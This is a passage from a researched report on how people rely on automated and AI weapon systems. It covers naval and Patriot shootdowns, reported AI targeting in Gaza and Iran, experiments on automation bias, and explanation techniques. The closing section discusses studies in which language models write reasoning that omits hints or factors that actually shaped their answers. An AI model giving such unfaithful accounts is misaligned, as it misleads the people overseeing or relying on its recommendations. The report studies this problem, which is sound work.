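The first error was identifying the airliner as an F-14. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield. An operator selected the airliner's track as it took off, but the IFF equipment kept monitoring the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds because its range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. It picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but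 the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The second error concerned altitude. In the last minute or so before launch, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without looking at the read-out in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit their belief.

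Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The aircraft had not answered his warnings, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. The crew over-trusted a single IFF reading, but they also trusted their colleagues' spoken reports over accurate data on their own consoles. Telling them to rely less on the machine would have made the second error worse. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, the captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship and its lack of military radar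 emissions. He was not in charge of the gun battle, so the comparison is imperfect, but his judgment shows that an officer could read the available data correctly at the time.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crowe still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. All three were judging their own service's conduct, and Iran did not supply the wreckage or flight recorder.

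Crowe's recommendation fits a broader argument in *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces the Vincennes and Patriot disasters partly to how the military buys and develops software. An accurate system can still be badly designed for people under pressure. On the Vincennes, a small read-out showed the correct altitude, and the IFF equipment could be receiving signals from one place while the operator was following an aircraft in another.

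In December 2024 a US Navy cruiser again misidentified aircraft, this time friendly ones. USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi drones and missiles had further strained the crew and that some of the causes were systemic. These findings do not establish whether the crew trusted their equipment too much or too little, and neither outlet blames AI.

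### What distrust cost

The clearest documented case of distrust is the reaction to the Patriot shootdowns. The standby order was meant to give people more control, but on Hawley's account it created the conditions for the second shootdown, because a routine command to get ready now allowed an automatic weapon to fire. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

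The restriction caused no deaths, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but it was still risky. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and probably the ninth, and that none had caused damage or loss of life. Commanders had good reason to distrust Patriot's identification of aircraft, but the restriction also covered missile defence, which Patriot had performed well. Specific distrust, in Lee and See's sense, would have restricted only the engagements that endangered friendly aircraft, as far as these could be separated from missile defence.

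A ship's crew can also leave a working weapon unused without distrusting it. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The usual explanation is that the officers did not expect Iraq to attack them, which is misplaced trust in people. The disaster affected what happened on the Vincennes a year later. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on the captain's decision.

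### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. They said the army had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

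The Israeli military disputes this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal requirements. The dispute is therefore about both what the software did and whether officers followed the rules for checking its output.

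If the officers' account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Confirming that a person is male can catch a woman wrongly marked as a fighter, but not a male civilian. At the reported accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been errors, and the check would have let through nearly all of the men among them. These figures don't show how many people Israel attacked. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming, but an intelligence officer reviewing a name usually faces no such deadline, so commanders could have allowed more time.

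### A school in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

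The claims about AI come from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan's (2026) newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Its headline goes too far, since AI is only one of several reported causes and the Pentagon has not published the review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the Maven system had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but AI's exact role remains unresolved.

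A missile sent to a site people have chosen is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterisation. If Bloomberg's account is correct, this was a failure of decision support and may have had little to do with an opaque model. A system that correctly matches a building to an old record will still recommend the wrong target if the building has since become a school. An analyst could have caught the error by asking how old the imagery was, without knowing how the software reached its recommendation.

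The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added AI could help if it uses newer or different information. If it uses the same records, it will have the same weakness as the Patriot crew's IFF query and may make analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

### Ukraine and Somalia

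Reporting from Ukraine covers performance more than error. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success in engaging targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures help explain why units want the technology, but they do not distinguish hits on the right target from hits on the wrong one. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer is more cautious, saying that the Minab strike exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

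*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars into the early US use of Maven in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the US began using AI in targeting. It found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The increase does not show that Maven caused the harm, since the number and type of strikes also affect how many civilians die. But it is a reason not to assume that AI made those strikes safer.

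### The cases that never reach an inquiry

These incidents are a poor sample of how people rely on weapons. Investigators studied the Patriot shootdowns because the dead were allied airmen and the air forces knew exactly which aircraft were missing. When a weapon kills an unidentified man in a war zone, there may be nobody who can show that he was a civilian. The sample also omits many successes, because an operator who rightly overrides a false alarm often leaves nothing to investigate. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army emerged from that war more confident in automatic mode.

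A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. A 1992 General Accounting Office report, quoted in the AI Incident Database, attributed the failure to a software problem. Patriot could therefore miss a real missile as well as mistake an aircraft for one, and a crew that simply trusted it less would have been no better protected against a missed missile.

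Even the total number of errors can mislead. US Patriots wrongly destroyed two aircraft in the 2003 campaign. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so the system looks very safe when measured by sorties, with roughly one error for every 20,000. Measured by engagements, the error rate is 18 per cent, or two of the 11 US Patriot engagements. The second figure is closer to what a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know, which is how often such a symbol is wrong. Neither figure includes the false tracks on which crews held fire.

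Inquiries also have to infer trust from conduct and from what people remember. Several sailors from the Vincennes sincerely recalled altitudes that the tapes contradicted. One man's figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had several witnesses wrongly agreeing that the airliner was descending before it was hit.

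## How do people rely on AI in experiments on lethal decisions?

Experimenters can record what a person decides without the machine, which an accident inquiry has to guess. Participants usually judge a target, receive advice and then judge it again, so researchers can compare both answers with the correct one. Researchers also control how often the advice is wrong. The experiments are less realistic than combat because nobody dies and most participants have never operated a weapon. Nearly all of this work concerns decision support, and in most of it the adviser gives a verdict without reasons.

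### Following random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

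The researchers showed participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The robot told them it could process such images but might make mistakes. It actually processed nothing, and it disagreed with half of their answers regardless of whether the answers were right. Participants never learned during the task who had been correct.

The first experiment compared a robot in the room with the same robot projected on a screen. The second, run online, compared a talking humanoid, a talking machine with no human features, and a machine that showed its verdicts in a text box.

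| | Students (135) | Online adults (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| First answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The reversal rates cover all first answers, right and wrong. Holbrook and colleagues say that people reversed right answers less often, and the students' figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. For every 100 disagreements, the students reversed about 58 answers and ended with about 18 fewer right ones, so they must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the rest, they reversed 53 per cent of their right first answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The same calculation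 for the online group gives 70 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's statistical model, so the estimate for that group is doubtful.

The drop in accuracy, 18 points for the students and 24 for the online group, applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the loss over all trials was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 points. This is still a large loss, given that the robot's advice was random.

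Participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often when it disagreed with them. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. People who believe a robot is better at the task have good reason to defer to it, so the error was in the belief, which they had little chance to correct without feedback. Students who gave way to the robot had also been less confident in their initial answers, at 49 per cent on average compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs.

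The robot's appearance made little difference. Its physical presence in the room had no detectable effect, and participants reversed 65.1 per cent of the answers disputed by the machine with a text box, against 67.9 per cent for the humanoid. An ordinary weapon display could presumably be just as persuasive. Participants resisted more when the robot disputed a civilian identification than when it disputed an enemy one, so bad advice moved them more easily towards sparing people than towards killing them.

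The experiments had no human adviser for comparison. People often change their minds when a colleague disagrees, and a confident stranger guessing at random might have had the same effect as the machine. The results show that people will follow worthless advice from a machine when they are unsure of themselves, but not that they defer to machines more than to other people.

### Experience with AI and the willingness to switch

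Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared how people respond to advice from an AI and from a human analyst. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They were told that the AI or analyst advising them was either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The experiment randomised whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice but also could not change their answers, so it cannot show how often people would have changed their minds unprompted.

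Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would strike a balance. They measured each participant's AI background with an index that combined a short quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and AI applications. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance that a participant would switch answers was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. In the raw data, switching peaked near the average participant's score. On this account, people with the least background were most prone to aversion, and people with a moderate amount were most prone to automation bias.

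The rise and fall in the switching rate is statistically solid, but the rate alone does not justify calling people with the most AI background balanced and those with the least averse. The group with the most background switched even less often. The rate also does not separate good switches from bad ones. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Among their switches that changed whether the answer was right, the share that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Few participants were at the top of the index, however, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 got both quiz questions right.

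Other factors had modest effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by three or four. People who got every practice round wrong switched in response to AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Participants followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in testing more than a human still in training. They seem to have trusted the AI more than the human only when neither had a track record.

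### The same task at West Point

The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. For *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 survey respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

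Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the two groups also differed in nationality and answered three years apart. AI background did not predict these errors once the statistical model accounted for the other factors, which does not fit well with the idea that knowledge of AI is what protects people.

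The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) as when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both. A military should want officers who pay attention to test evidence, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other. Relying on such descriptions would protect the cadets only if the descriptions were true.

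Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that whatever reduced automation bias among the cadets did not reduce their aversion to AI advice. The figure is hard to interpret. It is based on roughly as many trials as all the easier rounds with AI advice would have produced, so it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them rather than because they distrusted the AI.

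### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiments suggest algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the two experiments found strong evidence of this aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, and adding explanations reduced it.

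The researchers summarized what appears to be the same work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The researchers report no evidence of automation bias and caution that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This sample is more relevant than students, and the task is more realistic than remembering symbols. But a preference for human sources does not show that personnel relied on the software to the right degree. If they accept human intelligence too easily, they could trust the software less and still trust it too much. Finding out would require knowing how often the recommendations were right, and whether participants approved the right ones more often than the wrong ones.

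Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that they approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. The experiments don't refute this, because the officers were describing a wartime routine, and someone who would hesitate alone at a screen may not hesitate when the unit expects quick approvals. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individual operators would miss this over-reliance because it would come from headquarters.

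### What officers say and what they do

Surveys of serving officers also find caution, though they measure stated trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

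Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, with the highest number lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine, and lowered it more when the technology carried out strikes. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference. Lushenko also gave the survey to almost 500 officer cadets at US universities. *Trust but verify* reports that they were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with inaccurate systems.

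These officers never used a system, and the descriptions they were given included the number of civilian deaths. Trust concerns outcomes that are still uncertain, so a rating given once the result is known is closer to approval of the outcome than to trust. It is also weak evidence about reliance. Lushenko's earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), warns that officers can approve weapons they do not trust.

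Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found a similar difference between what people said and what they did. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then chose among five options for how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, all of them civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser.

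Cadets advised by the robot were more likely to question its standing to give such advice, and one wrote of not trusting a computer's morals. But as a group they changed their answers just as often, and most who did gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers did so again, and about half returned to their original choice.

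This study had the longest exposure of any of these experiments, but only its last task measured the effect of advice, and that task had no factually correct answer. Every cadet received the advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. With 62 participants, the study could also have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the robot and the human.

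The military experiments of 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor overturn the alarming rates that Holbrook and colleagues reported. Participants in the drone task were unsure what they had seen and could not look again, whereas the West Point cadets could check the aircraft and rarely followed wrong advice. People seem to rely on a machine most when they have little evidence of their own, and this pattern is a more useful guide than any single percentage. The newer studies also do not show how people respond to current AI, because the West Point advice was as scripted in 2025 as it had been in 2022. They mainly capture changes in what people expect of AI.

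### From the laboratory to a weapon crew

The artificial error rates distort the results most. Random advice is right half the time, and no competent military would field a system that inaccurate. Suppose the students' robot had been right 95 per cent of the time and they had responded to its disagreement exactly as before. Their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 89 per cent, because most of the robot's disagreements would have corrected real mistakes. Their readiness to give way, which lowered their accuracy in the experiment, would have raised it, though they would still have done worse than the robot alone.

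In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher and Hancock report five experiments on matching photographs of faces. People became more accurate when they received decisions from an aid that was more than 90 per cent accurate, but they overturned some of its correct decisions, missed some of its errors, and were never as accurate as the aid alone. The researchers had added errors that the real software did not make, to give participants mistakes to catch.

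Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A crew with a more accurate weapon would face fewer errors than the students did, but might miss a larger share of them.

It is unclear whether real stakes would make people rely on AI more or less. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, another face-matching study, found that wrong AI advice sharply reduced accuracy, and suggests that participants may agree too readily when mistakes have no consequences. Real consequences might make them look more carefully. But an operator who believes a missile is coming, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, has much more to lose by hesitating than a student in an experiment.

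Short sessions, such as the West Point survey with its median of 12 minutes, leave out fatigue, routine and the effect of a first bad failure. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people at different levels of tiredness detected undersea threats, with and without automatic cues. Participants relied on the cues in a reasonably calibrated way whether or not they were tired, but the cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, so sensible reliance on a system does not guarantee that it helps. Tired participants also grew more confident in their false alarms.

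Participants in these experiments could accept or reject each recommendation, which the operator of a radar-hunting munition usually cannot do. This is the most serious limitation in applying the results to autonomous weapons. None of the experiments tests whether people choose a weapon's area of operation well, keep the weapon away from places where it performs badly, or call it back when conditions change. Like the students, the operator lacks good independent evidence about the target. That is a reason to expect operators to rely heavily on the weapon, but it is an inference from a very different task.

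### What a field study would have to measure

A convincing study would follow trained crews for months on a system they will use, in exercises where the instructors know what every object is. For decision support, it would record each operator's judgement before the advice appears, then what they checked, how long they took and what they decided. It would analyse responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, because the overall acceptance rate cannot show whether operators' trust matches the system's reliability. Some crews would work without the system, to test whether it improves decisions, and others would receive equally accurate human advice, to test whether any excessive deference is specific to machines.

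The exercises should also include threats that the system misses. Kahn and colleagues concede that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

With an autonomous weapon, researchers would mainly measure whether crews launch, what limits they set on area and time, and whether they abort. Researchers could change the conditions without telling the crews, for instance by adding civilian radars that resemble hostile ones, and see whether crews shrink the area or decide not to launch. They would need to count the harm from needless restraint as well as from bad strikes, because otherwise a crew that never launched would score best. They should also vary the orders, because a commander's demand for speed may change reliance more than any feature of the display.

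These experiments need many trials when the system rarely makes errors. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs, researchers would need about 20,000 outputs to observe 100 genuine errors. Planting extra errors shortens the study but teaches crews that the system fails more often than it does. One solution would be to keep planted errors rare and pool the results of many crews, with some crews seeing only the system's natural errors as a check. Researchers have so far tended to favour control over realism. For example, after a pilot study recommended more rigorous experiments, a team working for the Australian Army Research Centre chose a choice-modelling experiment followed by an open-ended questionnaire.

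## What can be explained about an AI weapon, and do explanations help?

In most of those experiments, the machine gave a verdict without reasons. Engineers can add reasons to show an operator why a system chose a target, but this helps the operator tell good choices from bad ones less often than one would expect. Reasons improve decisions mainly when they make an answer quicker to check, and engineers designed many of the available techniques for other purposes.

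### Four people who need different answers

Suppose an image classifier labels a truck a missile launcher. The truck is carrying a bundle of drainage pipes and is parked beside an earth bank. Launcher crews often shelter behind such banks, so many launchers in the classifier's training pictures had one next to them. The classifier now relies partly on such banks to identify launchers, but nobody knows this yet.

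An engineer correcting a fault needs to know how the model computes its answer. A legal reviewer does not need this but does need to know the weapon's tested limits, including how often the classifier mistakes trucks for launchers and over what terrain. An operator needs to know what the weapon will attack and when it is likely to fail, ideally in concrete terms, such as a warning about trucks carrying long loads near earthworks. After a strike, an investigator needs to know what the camera recorded, how the model classified it, and what the people involved saw and did.

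None of them can look up the reason, because a neural network doesn't store one. It turns pixels into a score through millions of multiplications and additions, and an engineer could print out every number without learning why this truck scored as it did. Engineers have several other ways to investigate the score, and each would show something different about the truck.

### What the tools would show about the truck

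The most direct approach is to use a model simple enough to read. A short decision tree might label a vehicle a launcher if it has at least four axles and carries a long tube. Anyone can see that a truck full of pipes might satisfy that rule. But software, usually a neural network, must first find the axles and tubes in the picture, and the mistake may lie in that network, which people can't read as they can the rule.

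A saliency map colours the picture to show which areas affected the result, without changing the network. The simplest kind calculates, for every pixel, how much the launcher score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A bright patch over the bank would give an engineer good reason to suspect the training pictures. A bright patch over the pipes would look reassuring, but it would be equally consistent with a real launcher and with a load of pipes, because the map doesn't show whether the network has mistaken one object for another.

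LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works by experiment. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes it as one of the most popular techniques for opaque systems. For a picture, the software divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the scores by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

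$$\sum_k \pi_k \Bigl( f(x_k) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{kj} \Bigr)^2$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the classifier's score for copy $k$, and $z_{kj}$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 otherwise. The factor $\pi_k$ makes copies that resemble the original count more. Each weight $w_j$ estimates how much patch $j$ adds to the score, and the list of weights is the explanation.

The list is easy to read, but it is an approximation. Suppose only the pipes and the bank matter, and the four combinations count equally.

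| Visible in the picture | Classifier's launcher score | Score from the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes and bank | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Pipes only | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Bank only | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The weighted sum gives the pipes a weight of 0.36 and the bank 0.31. An engineer would learn from this that the bank matters, which is the important discovery. But the weights also suggest that either feature would raise the score a lot by itself, when neither does much without the other. A crew that relied on the weights would worry too much about pipe trucks on an open road.

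A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. With flat ground in place of the bank, the score falls to 0.30 and the label changes to "truck". This is probably the most useful form for a legal reviewer, because testers can photograph the same truck in both places and see whether the label changes. The weakness is that many different changes would flip the label. Removing the pipes would also flip it, and software that looks for the smallest change often finds a scatter of slightly altered pixels that nobody would notice. An explanation based on those pixels would be accurate but wouldn't help a crew.

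Uncertainty estimates add a probability to the label, such as an 87 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Puscas is sceptical of such displays, and asks whether 87 per cent is enough to engage, what the remaining 13 per cent means, and whether the screen should show certainty or uncertainty. If the estimate is well calibrated, 87 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers. But this holds only for a mix of vehicles like the one in the tests. If half the test vehicles were launchers, but only one in 50 is a launcher where the weapon is flying, the same score implies a probability of about 12 per cent, even if each type of vehicle looks the same as it did in testing.

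Engineers can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works for some unfamiliar objects, but it would probably fail for the truck, because models trained on the same pictures would all have learned to associate banks with launchers.

The interface determines how much of this reaches the operator. Puscas distinguishes explanations of what a system did from displays of its behaviour in real time, and thinks the displays are arguably more valuable during operations. She also warns that many visual tools are so complex that mostly machine-learning experts understand them. For the truck, the best screen might show an enlarged picture, the time it was taken and a second view from another angle, with no explanation of the model. An analyst might well recognise the pipes from the second view.

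An event log helps investigators. For the truck, it would need to record the original image, the model version, the score, the attack threshold, what the operator's screen displayed and what the operator did. Engineers could then run the same model on the same image and apply the other tools without time pressure. The log alone would not show why the classifier made its mistake, and if it held only the label and the score, nobody could find out later.

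### A machine that records its own reasons

Some designs would record the reasons for a machine's actions as it operates. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes one for robots that inspect nuclear waste stores. A central program converts sensor data into logical statements, called beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". It then selects from plans that people wrote in advance and records which belief triggered which plan. If an operator asked why a robot went to waypoint C instead of B, the software could report that the sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B and show a picture of it.

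The program could also rehearse an action without carrying it out. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain spot and learn that the spot is too close to a waste drum. A legal reviewer could use the same function to ask a weapon's software about a strike inside a protected area, long before anyone armed the weapon. Luckcuck and colleagues add that engineers can check mathematically whether such a program always acts as its specification requires. The researchers had not yet built the system when they described it, and their example does not involve weapons.

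In the truck case, the log would show that the belief "launcher at this position" triggered the plan to attack, which would rule out a fault in the plan. But the design leaves image recognition to neural networks, so the log would not explain why the system mistook the truck for a launcher. The mathematical check has the same limit, because a program can respond correctly to all its beliefs even when one of them is false.

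### How an explanation misleads

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. LIME's weights are only partly faithful in the truck example, and the same problem affects other techniques that build a simple imitation of an opaque model. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) notes that such imitations only approximate the model and may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside it. She cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

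Saliency maps can also be unfaithful by mostly tracing edges in the picture instead of showing what the network relied on. Engineers can test for this by scrambling the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend much on what the network learned. Some widely used methods have failed this test. Their maps would outline a truck neatly even if the classifier had misidentified it or wasn't working at all.

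Explanations can also be unstable. LIME blanks out patches at random, so two runs on the same picture may produce different weights, and Puscas notes that the method has at times proved unreliable. If one run ranks the bank first and the next ranks it fourth, an engineer will notice and repeat the test, but an operator who sees only one run cannot tell that the ranking varies.

Even a faithful and stable explanation can persuade people of something false. A map that highlights the pipes may be accurate, but it directs the analyst to the feature that makes the truck look like a launcher. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, reports that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, in one study regardless of the explanation's quality. It adds that when an explanation conflicts with people's expectations, they may find it easier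 to explain the difference away than to reject the advice.

Developers would need to test their explanations on people to find such effects, and they rarely do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives its main finding in its title. An armed force that buys a weapon with an explanation feature should therefore not assume that anyone has shown that the feature helps.

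### Written reasons from language models

The problem of faithfulness is more acute with language models because they can produce fluent reasons for a recommendation. A model used in targeting support might summarise intelligence reports on the truck, recommend treating it as a launcher, and cite the number of axles, the long tubes and the sheltered position. Its answer may read like an analyst's memo, but the model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

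*WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios for testing language models, offers some evidence that written reasoning helps. When five models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, their legal compliance scores rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and decision quality rose by 0.02 points. Models that had to write out their reasoning were more likely to raise legal considerations before deciding, and *WARBENCH* concludes that written reasoning is a highly effective safeguard.

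An improvement of 3.8 points is too small to support that conclusion. The improvement is also in the quality of the answers, and a model can answer better after writing out its reasoning even if that reasoning omits the factor that decided the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as a separate question and warns that unfaithful reasoning may lead users in high-stakes work to overestimate how well they understand a model.

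To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, for example that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model changes its answer to D, the hint presumably influenced it, and researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges this. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, described the influence of such a hint 59 per cent of the time, while a comparable model's did so 7 per cent of the time without that training.

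*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's working text and its final answer. A user who sees only the answer may miss an influence that the working text mentions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model is committed to an answer before it writes its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the percentages vary with the classifier researchers use to judge the reasoning, so the 59 per cent is not a fixed property even of R1, let alone of newer models.

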